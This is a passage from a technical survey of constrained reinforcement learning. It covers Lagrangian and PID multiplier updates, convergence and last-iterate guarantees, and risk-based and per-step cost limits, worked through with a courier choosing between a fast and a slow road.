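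The experiments also use step sizes that differ from those in the proof. For their simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues used learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the actor, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the critic and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the multiplier. The multiplier's rate is by far the lowest, as the theory requires, but it barely falls during training, and the critic's rate is lower than the actor's. Although learning rates for different quantities are not strictly comparable, the proof does not cover these settings.

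*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) added a learned multiplier, λ, to two popular algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Both algorithms limit how much one update can change the policy, which reduces the damage from a noisy batch. The constrained versions, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, improve the policy by gradient ascent on the penalised objective and adjust λ by gradient descent. They have since become standard baselines.

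Ray and colleagues allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Their simpler robots collected 30 episodes per batch. If λ changes once per batch, a run of ten million steps allows only about 330 updates, each based on the average of 30 noisy episode costs. Ray and colleagues still prefer an adaptive penalty to a fixed one, partly because a coefficient that suits the finished policy does not ensure safety earlier in training.

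A changing multiplier also makes the policy learning rate hard to set, because the appropriate step size depends on λ. Chen and colleagues held λ fixed in a simulated driving task and compared two policy learning rates. A rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1, but worse at λ = 5. They explain this with a bound on how sharply the gradient can change, which grows as L_R + λL_C, where L_R and L_C are the corresponding bounds for reward and cost. Minimising their error bounds gives learning rates proportional to 1/(L_R + λL_C) or to its square. The derivation assumes a strongly convex problem, which neural-network policies don't generally provide. Stooke and colleagues use a cruder correction, dividing the whole policy gradient by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier no longer produces a large step. At λ = 7, for example, reward has a weight of 1/8 and cost 7/8.

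### PID control of the multiplier

If λ starts at 0 and we ignore the floor at zero, the standard update makes λ equal to η times the running total of past excess cost. Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues identify it as the reason cost often oscillates around the budget in Lagrangian training. The total grows as long as cost exceeds the budget, so λ peaks only when cost has come back down to the budget. The penalty is then too high and pushes cost well below the budget, after which λ falls too far and the cycle can repeat.

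Their remedy is the PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms and widely used in industry. At each iteration it computes

Δ = J_c − d,

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

∂ = max(0, J_c − previous J_c),

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the three terms, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard update. The table shows how the courier's multiplier changes through a burst of fast driving, with all three constants set to 10. The costs in the table are fixed in advance, and the cost before the first row is also 0.4.

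| Cost J_c | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | λ with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The integral term alone peaks one step after the cost, whereas λ computed from all three terms peaks at the same step as the cost and falls as soon as the cost falls.

The proportional term works like friction. Let the courier's probability p of taking the fast road follow the gradient of the Lagrangian continuously, so that p changes at a rate of 7 − λ. Under integral control λ changes at a rate of K_I(p − 0.5). Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

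p″ = −K_I (p − 0.5),

the equation of a frictionless spring, so p swings around 0.5 without settling. With the proportional term, the equation becomes

p″ = −K_I (p − 0.5) − K_P p′,

and the swings die out. Stooke and colleagues derive a general version of this result, building on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr. In the general version the objective and the constraint may be curved, which can supply some friction of its own. The courier has none because both are straight lines in p.

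The derivative term raises λ while cost is increasing, even if cost is still within the budget. In the courier's equations without the proportional term, it divides the rate at which p rises by 1 + K_D. The term never slows the return to safety, because the algorithm ignores decreases in cost.

The integral term is still necessary because, when the cost has settled at the budget, Δ and ∂ are both zero and only the accumulated total can hold λ at 7. With a proportional term alone and K_P = 70, the courier would settle at a cost of 0.6, because λ would reach 7 only if the cost stayed 0.1 above the budget.

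Raising K_I alone can also reduce the swings. Stooke and colleagues tried this with a simulated four-legged robot that has to press buttons. A high K_I removed the swings in cost, but λ jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady. Stooke and colleagues also train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic of r − λc goes out of date whenever λ changes quickly.

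The constants still depend on the units of reward. If the courier's pay is in cents instead of dollars, the right multiplier is 700 instead of 7, and a controller with the same constants takes far longer to reach it. The invariance to reward scale that Tessler and colleagues list among RCPO's advantages applies to the best policy under the constraint, but not to the speed of learning. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives the two equal influence. In a simple navigation task, this made the learning curves nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

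PID control has less theoretical support than slower multiplier updates. Convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning have usually relied on the multiplier changing slowly, but PID control's proportional and derivative terms make it respond quickly. Stooke and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of their method to future work.

### A method with a convergence rate

Guarantees like Borkar's and RCPO's cover only convergence in the limit, not the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy. Ding and colleagues prove a convergence rate for the natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD) method.

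Suppose the courier's policy has one parameter θ, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the fast road. The ordinary gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(7 − λ). When p is 0.01, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, so a courier who has nearly stopped using the fast road returns to it very slowly, even if λ is far below 7. The natural gradient divides the ordinary gradient by p(1 − p), which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to θ, so it equals 7 − λ.

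For a policy that stores a separate parameter for every state-action pair, the natural gradient step has a simple form:

π_{t+1}(a | s) is proportional to π_t(a | s) × exp( η₁ (A_r − λ_t A_c) / (1 − γ) ),

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η₂ (J_c(π_t) − d), kept between 0 and 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

Here ξ is the slack of a known safe policy. Each update multiplies the probability of an action by a factor that grows with its penalised advantage. In the courier's undiscounted problem, each update multiplies the odds of taking the fast road by exp(η₁(7 − λ)). With η₁ = 0.1 and λ = 0, this factor is about 2, so a 50% probability becomes 67%. At λ = 7, the odds don't change.

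If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and the algorithm runs for T updates, then for suitable step sizes

average of V* − J_r(π_t) ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T),

average of J_c(π_t) − d ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T).

The updates to λ partly explain why the average excess cost shrinks. Each update raises λ by at least η₂(J_c − d), unless λ is at its upper limit. If λ never reaches that limit, the total excess cost over the run is at most the final λ divided by η₂. The theorem sets η₂ to 2(1 − γ)/√T, so the total grows only as √T, and the average shrinks as 1/√T.

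The bounds for NPG-PD do not depend on the number of states or actions. For a version that uses the ordinary gradient on the action probabilities, Ding and colleagues could prove only a rate of 1/T^¼, with a constant that grows with both numbers. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many updates, compared with four times for NPG-PD. But the constants are large even for NPG-PD. With γ = 0.9, returns are at most 10, and guaranteeing an average gap of 0.1 takes 49 million updates in the worst case, though an actual run may need far fewer.

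The theorem also requires a known slack ξ, the exact value of every advantage, and a number of updates chosen in advance. With neural networks, the bounds include an approximation error that more training does not remove. Both bounds apply to averages over the whole run, so policies under budget can offset policies over it. An agent can achieve these averages by picking one of the T policies at random for each episode, but the final policy may not.

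### How much data do the algorithms need?

An algorithm that learns from experience has to estimate the advantages and costs that NPG-PD takes as given. The algorithm in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also has to learn a compact description of the environment. The table compares its bounds with earlier ones, leaving out constants and logarithms.

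| Result | What it counts | What must be at most ε | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, exact values | Policy updates | Average reward gap and excess cost | 1/ε² |
| Same method, estimated values | Trajectories | Average reward gap and excess cost | 1/ε⁴ |
| Panda and Bhatnagar | Environment steps | Squared gradient of the Lagrangian | 1/ε^2.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, returned policies | Sampling rounds | Average reward gap and excess cost | 1/ε² |
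| Same method, executed policies | Sampling rounds | Average reward gap and excess cost | 1/ε⁴ |

These rates can't be ranked directly because 1/ε^2.5 is for a weaker target than 1/ε⁴. That target is a small gradient, which means that small changes to the policy no longer help much, though a very different policy could still earn far more. Panda and Bhatnagar emphasise that their rate matches an earlier one for actor-critic methods without constraints, so adding a multiplier on a third time scale did not worsen the rate.

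Zhou and colleagues study environments with continuous states in which each transition probability is the product of two short lists of numbers, one describing the current state and action and the other the next state. Earlier methods assumed that the designer knew the list for the state and action, or that there were few enough states to store in a table. Their algorithm fits both lists to the data, adds a bonus to the reward and safety estimates of poorly explored actions, finds the best policy for the current multiplier, and then updates the multiplier in the usual way.

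To learn the lists, the agent has to try random actions, which for a courier can cause real near misses. Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish the policies the algorithm returns from those it executes while exploring. If every exploratory action is random, the total reward gap and excess cost of the returned policies over K rounds grow as √K, which gives the 1/ε² in the table, but the agent behaves randomly throughout. If the probability of a random action in round k is instead k^−¼, the totals for the executed policies grow as K^¾, which gives 1/ε⁴.

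These totals measure soft violation, which lets safe rounds cancel unsafe ones. A courier who drives fast in every odd round and slowly in every even one has a total excess of zero. Hard violation counts only the rounds over budget, so for the same courier it grows by 0.25 per round on average. To control hard violation, Zhou and colleagues raise the multiplier step by step within each round until the policy is within budget under a deliberately pessimistic estimate. If no policy passes before the multiplier reaches a cap, the algorithm uses the last one anyway. Limiting both the average reward gap and the average hard violation of the executed policies to ε takes about 1/ε⁸ rounds.

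All of these results assume that the true environment is among a finite set of candidate models and that the algorithm can fit and plan exactly. Each round also takes many steps, about 103 on average with γ = 0.99, because the agent has to reach a suitably random state before it starts to record data. The bounds leave out the costs that the agent incurs on the way to that state.

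## Why can the final policy be wrong when the penalty weight is right?

At the courier's optimal multiplier, 7, the two roads are equally good. The fast road is better at any lower multiplier and the slow road at any higher one, so no multiplier makes the even split the only best choice.

Dual descent finds the best policy for the current multiplier λ, then updates λ. Suppose the step size is 0.4. At λ = 6.9, the courier always drives fast. The cost of 1 is 0.5 over budget, so λ rises by 0.2 to 7.1. The courier now always drives slowly, the cost is 0.5 under budget, and λ falls back to 6.9. This cycle repeats forever. The final policy is therefore either fast driving, which incurs twice the permitted cost, or slow driving, which earns 3 instead of 6.5. The average of the two policies is optimal, earning 6.5 at a cost of 0.5.

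A smaller step size brings the multiplier closer to 7 but does not improve the policy. With a step size of 0.04, λ can alternate between 6.99 and 7.01 while the courier still switches between roads. The dual function has a slope of −0.5 below 7 and +0.5 above it, so the updates don't get smaller as λ approaches the minimum.

Primal-dual methods change the policy gradually, which turns the jumps into swings. Write x for p − 0.5 and y for λ − 7, and update both at once with step size η:

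x ← x − ηy, y ← y + ηx.

Each update multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from the solution, by 1 + η². The swings therefore grow until p reaches 0 or 1. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) reports persistent swings in small, randomly generated CMDPs. Raising the learning rate of the standard methods made the swings faster, but no learning rate made them smaller.

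Other constrained problems share the courier's difficulty. As Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, every optimal constrained policy maximises the penalised reward at the optimal multiplier, but a policy that maximises this reward may not solve the constrained problem. With the multiplier fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic solution. If the constrained problem requires a randomised policy, that policy and the deterministic solution earn the same penalised reward, so an algorithm that maximises it may return either. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the term "scalarisation fallacy" for the belief that solving the MDP with the right multiplier solves the constrained problem.

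### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the fallacy with a robot that monitors two regions, R1 and R2, with a state R0 between them. From R0 the robot must enter one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in R0. A robot that picks between its two available actions with equal probability spends a third of its time in each state, which is optimal.

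No fixed weighting of the rewards makes a learner divide its time as required. Suppose the designer rewards each step in R0 with 1, each step in R1 with λ₁ and each step in R2 with λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the robot earns most by returning to R0 at every opportunity, so it spends half its time there and can't give each region a third. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the robot earns most by staying in R1 forever. Likewise, it earns most by staying in R2 if λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same, including the optimal one and the one that never leaves R1.

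A robot with memory could meet the requirement without randomising, by repeating the sequence R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2. It would need to keep track of which region it had neglected.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy is to use the multipliers as that memory. The agent learns a single policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input and maximises the weighted reward for any values of them. Training samples these values instead of searching for the right ones. During deployment, the agent repeatedly acts for a fixed number of steps, compares what it has measured with the requirements, and updates the multipliers in the usual way. As long as a multiplier stays above zero, it rises and falls with the accumulated shortfall in its requirement. When the robot has neglected R1 for long enough, λ₁ exceeds the other weights and the policy sends the robot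 there.

Besides the Slater condition, the guarantee assumes that a single step's reward differs from its requirement by at most B, and that the measurements are unbiased estimates of each policy's long-run averages. Under these assumptions, the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and its expected average reward is at least

(best constrained value) − ηB²/2,

where η is the step size of the multiplier. For a courier who makes one delivery a day, B is 0.5, so a step size of 0.4 loses at most 0.05 of the 6.5 per delivery.

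A smaller step size tightens this bound but makes the agent slower to respond. If the multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.2 after each fast delivery, the courier drives fast about 35 times in a row before first taking the slow road. With a step size of 0.04, the courier drives fast about 350 times in a row. Neither run affects the long-run average, but both put people on the road at greater risk while they last.

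Standard primal-dual training can also meet the requirements on average if it never stops, but it reacts even later because it has to relearn the policy each time the multipliers change. In the monitoring problem, its policy took about 8,000 more rounds to switch after λ₁ passed 1, whereas the policy with multipliers as inputs switched immediately. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested their method on a continuous version with four regions, whose requirements ranged from 5% to 20% of the robot's time. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements.

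Later papers adapt the idea. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks accumulated violation and proves that total violation over T steps grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to many agents that agree on the multipliers over a communication network. Its experiments use a fixed step size, which leaves the multipliers near, but not exactly at, their optimal values.

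### Why not deploy the average?

An agent that can't keep measuring costs after training needs a single fixed policy. Since the average of the courier's policies is optimal, one option is to store every policy from training and pick one at random. With neural networks, this means storing thousands of copies. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random draw, so if a company drew one of the two policies for each of its couriers, about half of them would drive fast on every delivery.

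Averaging occupancy measures solves the problem, at least when there are few enough states to list. Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't, because the averaged parameters don't produce the averaged behaviour. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) convert the averaged measure into one policy. Its shortfall on an objective that combines several rewards shrinks as 1/√T over T episodes. With high probability, every policy they execute along the way also meets the constraints, provided the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its cost from the start.

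### Violations that cancel out

Soft violation lets the alternating courier's safe episodes cancel the unsafe ones, and the usual measure of lost reward has the same weakness. Regret adds up V* − J_r(π_k) over K episodes. For this courier the terms are −3.5 and 3.5, so the total returns to zero after every second episode. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation. Strong regret keeps only the positive parts:

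strong regret = Σ max(0, V* − J_r(π_k)).

By this measure, the courier loses an average of 1.75 in reward per episode. The corresponding measure for cost is strong violation, also called hard violation, which Zhou and colleagues control.

A bound on strong violation limits the number of unsafe episodes. If the total violation over K episodes is at most K^α, then at most K^α/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with such a bound for an unknown environment. Its bounds on strong regret and strong violation both grow as K^0.93. The bound on the fraction of unsafe episodes therefore falls as K^−0.07, so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) lowers the growth of both bounds to √K.

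Even a √K bound doesn't guarantee a good final policy. A courier could split evenly between the roads except on deliveries 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when the courier always drives fast. Strong violation then grows as 0.5√K, but the lapses never end, and training might stop on one of them. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) rules out such endless lapses by bounding the number of episodes with an error above ε, for every ε at once and however long the run.

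### Entropy regularisation

To make the last iterate, the final policy of the run, reliable, an algorithm has to remove the tie between policies. The commonest way is to add a small reward for randomness. For the courier, the entropy of a policy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the courier always takes the same road. If the algorithm adds τ times the entropy to the Lagrangian, the courier's best response becomes

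p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 7)/τ)).

This is a smooth curve instead of a jump from 1 to 0, and each multiplier has exactly one best response. The table shows the dual descent from the start of the section, rerun with τ = 0.1.

| Update | λ without entropy | p without entropy | λ with entropy | p with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 0 | 6.992 | 0.519 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 1 | 7.000 | 0.500 |

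If τ is only 0.01, the curve is so steep that p is again almost 1 at 6.9 and almost 0 at 7.1, and the courier keeps alternating. The multiplier's step size must therefore shrink along with τ. But τ can't be large either, because the entropy reward distorts the policy. If a third road earned 9.9 at a cost of 1, the courier should never take it, yet with τ = 0.1 the courier would take it 37% as often as the fast road.

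Many methods also add a term proportional to λ² that pulls the multiplier towards zero. This damps the multiplier's swings, but it lets cost settle above the budget. If the term is 0.005λ², the courier's multiplier stops changing when p − 0.5 = 0.01λ, which puts p at about 0.57.

Ding and colleagues use both terms in a method that updates the policy and the multiplier together with the same step size. After about 1/ε⁶ updates, the current policy is within ε of the best reward and at most ε over budget. Their proof covers a single constraint and requires the algorithm to keep every action's probability above a small floor. Müller and colleagues remove the floor and allow several constraints, but their bound on the number of updates is larger, at 1/ε¹⁰.

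*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved these rates considerably. Its dual descent method solves the entropy-regularised problem almost exactly before each multiplier update and needs about 1/ε² policy steps in total. With only one policy step per multiplier update, the bound is 1/ε⁵. One step is enough because each update changes the multiplier so little that the best policy for it hardly changes.

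They then show that if the initial policy is already very close to the best response for the initial multiplier, each later policy step roughly squares the remaining error, which shrinks a small error much faster than halving it would. With K policy steps per multiplier update, the bound becomes 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K), so the exponent is 3.5 for one step, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three. Once the multiplier has converged, the algorithm uses it to compute the final policy afresh, which works only because the entropy term makes the best response unique.

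Regularised methods can also aim below the budget to avoid violating it. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, tighten the budget by a margin that shrinks as t^−1/6 over episodes t. The errors from learning and optimisation shrink at least as fast, so after some point the margin covers them in every episode. Strong violation then stays constant up to logarithmic factors, while strong regret grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes. With settings chosen for a target ε, about 1/ε⁴ updates give a policy within ε of the best reward and with no violation. The near-zero violations measured in their experiments are encouraging, but Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theorem's margin by 10⁻⁵ for those experiments because it was too cautious.

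### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods leave the Lagrangian unchanged and alter the updates instead. Each player moves along a forecast of the next gradient, found by extending the latest change. For the courier,

x ← x − η(2y − y_previous), y ← y + η(2x − x_previous).

When the multiplier is rising, the courier responds as though it had already risen further and starts slowing down earlier. With η = 0.1, the distance from the solution eventually shrinks by about 0.5% per update, whereas ordinary updates increase it by about 0.5%.

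In this one-state problem, convergence follows from known results on zero-sum games. Larger problems need a new proof because there may be no single policy that is optimal from every state. Ding and colleagues prove that the distance to the set of solutions shrinks by at least a constant factor per update, so each extra digit of accuracy takes a similar number of updates. But the factor depends on the problem and can be so close to 1 that the guarantee is of little use. The proof also requires that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that the agent has some chance of starting in every state.

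In a small test with the same step size for every method, the ordinary NPG-PD method kept oscillating and ended up violating the constraint. The optimistic method barely oscillated and earned the most reward of those that met the constraint. The entropy-regularised method settled at slightly less reward, which is consistent with its distorted objective. PID control avoided the oscillations but earned far less reward.

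The same issue arises in training language models on human feedback under safety constraints. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows by example that standard primal-dual training may not converge even when there is only one saddle point, and proves that an optimistic version does.

### The augmented Lagrangian

A third way to break the tie is to penalise the square of the violation. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, apply this classic technique from constrained optimisation. With one cost, the agent maximises

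J_r(π) − (β/2) × max(0, J_c(π) − d + λ/β)²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. While the bracket is positive, the weight on an extra unit of cost is λ + β(J_c − d), so it rises with the current violation, much as it does under the proportional term of PID control.

The courier's best response is now p = 0.5 + (7 − λ)/β, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 7, only the even split is optimal. With β = 20 and λ = 0, the courier takes the fast road 85% of the time. The method then raises λ by β/2 times the excess cost, to 3.5, and the courier's probability of taking the fast road falls to 67.5%. Each further update halves the distance from λ to 7 and from p to 0.5. Without these updates, the courier would stay at 85%, and only a very large β would bring the cost close to the budget. That would make the policy hard to optimise, because a small change in p would change the gradient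 sharply.

Finding the best response is harder than in an ordinary MDP because the weight on cost depends on the cost of the policy being trained. Lu and colleagues show that standard policy-gradient algorithms can still estimate the required gradient. Their method takes about 1/ε² multiplier updates. The t-th update requires a policy accurate to about 1/t², which takes about t² gradient steps, so the total is about 1/ε⁶ gradient steps.

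### What the rates assume

The table compares the work needed to find a final policy that is within ε of the best reward and at most ε over budget. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, and applies to problems with finitely many states where the algorithm can compute any policy's value exactly.

| Method | Policy steps | Extra work when ε halves | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | Episodes of fixed length |
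| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | One constraint, floor on action probabilities |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Every state is a possible start |
| Lu and colleagues, regularised, one policy step per update | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times | Accurate initial policy |
| Lu and colleagues, regularised dual descent | 1/ε² | 4 times | Nearly exact policy before each update |
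| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | Logarithmic | Very little | Every state is a possible start, similar optimal policies, unknown constant |

The requirement that every state be a possible start is more restrictive in constrained problems than in ordinary reinforcement learning. In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is optimal from every state, so a designer can meet the requirement by starting training runs in random states. Adding starting states to a constrained problem changes how much of the budget each state may use, as the courier's second depot did, and so can change the optimal policy. The regularised methods of Lu and colleagues do not have this requirement.

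They also extend their fastest single-step method to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of features. The 1/ε^3.5 rate still holds if the error from the limited features is of order ε⁴. The tolerance is ε⁸ for the regularised method of Ding and colleagues and ε¹⁶ for the augmented Lagrangian. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the three tolerances are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶.

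## What does a limit on average cost leave unprotected, and which methods protect more?

Two robots each have a budget of 1 for expected cost per episode. One scrapes a wall in every episode, at a cost of 1. The other has an accident with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100, and no incidents in the rest. Both meet the budget with an expected cost of 1, so if they earn the same reward, a Lagrangian method ranks them equally.

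A budget on expected cost gives some protection against catastrophes. If episode costs are nonnegative and average 1, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1% of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most 0.1% can cost 1,000 or more. The accident-prone robot has accidents as often as this inequality allows. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable has to limit something other than the average.

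### Limits on the worst episodes

Let C be the total cost of a single episode, so that J_c is the average of C. A chance constraint sets a level ℓ and a tolerated frequency ε, and requires

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

In finance, the value at risk (VaR) is the lowest level that C exceeds with probability at most ε. The chance constraint holds exactly when the VaR is at most ℓ. With ε = 5%, the accident-prone robot has a VaR of 0, because 99% of its episodes have zero cost. The VaR would still be 0 if each accident had a cost of a million, because a chance constraint doesn't limit how bad the tolerated episodes can be.

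Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the standard formula

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε }.

For the accident-prone robot, the minimum is at η = 0, which gives a CVaR of 0.01 × 100 / 0.05 = 20. This is the average cost of the five worst episodes in a hundred, since one has a cost of 100 and the other four have a cost of 0. The robot that only scrapes things has a CVaR of 1, so a CVaR limit of 1 allows it but rules out the accident-prone robot.

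CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes, is never below the VaR or the overall average cost. A CVaR limit of ℓ therefore implies both the chance constraint and an expected-cost budget of ℓ, but neither implies the CVaR limit. An almost-sure constraint, P(C ≤ ℓ) = 1, is stricter and implies all three.

In principle, a chance constraint fits the CMDP framework, since the designer can assign a cost of 1 at the end of any episode whose total exceeds ℓ and set the budget to ε. But rare events are hard to learn from. If accidents happen in 1% of episodes and the agent collects 30 episodes per batch, about 74% of batches contain no accident. CVaR estimates have a similar weakness because they rely on the worst few episodes in each batch.

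Tangri and Calliess instead use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost, which the agent can estimate from the whole batch. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance constraint holds if μ ≤ ℓ and

(1/ε − 1) σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)².

For ε = 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This margin is large, but the inequality holds for every distribution, whereas assuming a bell curve can badly underestimate the risk. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot with a limited battery had a mean about six standard deviations below the limit. Under a bell curve, it would exceed the limit in around one in a billion episodes, but it did so in 0.2%, about two million times as often. That was still well within the permitted 2%, but the robot earned less than half the reward of a method that exceeded the limit in 3% of episodes. The approach works best when most episodes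 have some cost, because otherwise the mean and standard deviation are hard to estimate.

The table applies each limit to the courier, whose cost is 1 on the fast road and 0 on the slow one, with ℓ = 0.5 and ε = 10%.

| Limit on the courier's cost | Highest probability of the fast road | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Above 0.5 on at most 10% of deliveries | 0.1 | 3.7 |
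| Worst 10% of deliveries average at most 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.35 |
| Cantelli condition | 0.026 | 3.18 |
| Never above 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

For the courier, the almost-sure limit is the strictest of the five. In other problems, the Cantelli condition can rule out policies that never exceed the limit, if their cost varies enough between episodes.

### Limits at every step

A robot can stay within its total budget and still spend all of it in one dangerous moment. Wachi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of per-step constraint that address this. The weaker kind limits the expected cost at each step t:

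E[c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ_t for every t.

A per-step limit can bound the expected cost at each step, or it can impose the stronger requirement that c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ_t with probability one. Only the stronger requirement rules out rare disasters, because an expectation averages over episodes. For example, a 1% chance of an accident costing 100 at step 50 satisfies a limit of 1 on the expected cost at that step. If every step costs at most ξ, the discounted total is at most ξ/(1 − γ), so per-step limits also limit the total, though often loosely.

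An almost-sure limit on the total can also become a per-step rule. Let b_t be the budget that remains at step t, starting from b_0 = d. After a cost of c_t, the remaining budget is

b_{t+1} = (b_t − c_t) / γ.

If costs can't be negative, the total discounted cost stays within the budget exactly when the cost at each step, c_t, is no more than the remaining budget, b_t. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 2, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 in the first step has (2 − 1)/0.9 ≈ 1.11 left, because later costs count for less. The agent has to treat b_t as part of its state, since the same action may be acceptable early in an episode and forbidden later.

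Wachi and colleagues also present the ordinary expected-cost budget as a special case of expected per-step limits. In their proof, the limits ξ_t can depend on the policy, but the claim is false if the limits are fixed. Suppose an episode has two steps and an expected budget of 1 without discounting. One feasible policy incurs a cost of 1 in the first step, and another incurs it in the second. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 in each step, so they would also allow a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in both steps and exceeds the budget with a total of 2.

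### Safety during training

Each of these constraints applies to a single policy. A designer also has to decide whether every policy the agent tries while learning must meet them, or only the final one.

Lagrangian methods are safe once the policy converges but offer no guarantee for the policies along the way, as *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out. The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded its cost limit. Starting with a large multiplier helps for a while. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tried a starting value of 1,000 in two simple tasks, and the agent stayed within its limit, but its reward could fall substantially. The paper also argues that a high starting value gives no lasting protection, because once the multiplier has fallen, the agent may learn a new skill whose costs rise faster than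 the multiplier can. One of its simulated robots stayed roughly within its limit until around update 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply.

Violations during training may not matter if the agent learns in a simulator. Wachi and colleagues note that learning from recorded data is also safe, because the agent takes no actions in the real environment. The first option requires a good simulator, and the second requires enough data. An agent that has to learn on a real road or production line needs other methods.

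### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, aims to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Instead of adjusting a multiplier gradually, it solves a small constrained problem at each update. If π_k is the current policy, the next one is the solution to

maximise E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

The expectations average over the states that π_k visits and the actions that the new policy π would take there, so the agent can estimate them without trying π. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within distance δ form the trust region. This small problem has its own multiplier, which CPO computes from scratch at every update, so it can't lag behind the policy.

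With exact values, CPO handles the courier's single decision perfectly. The left side of the cost constraint equals p, the probability of taking the fast road. The courier starts on the slow road, and each update raises p until it reaches 0.5, where it stays.

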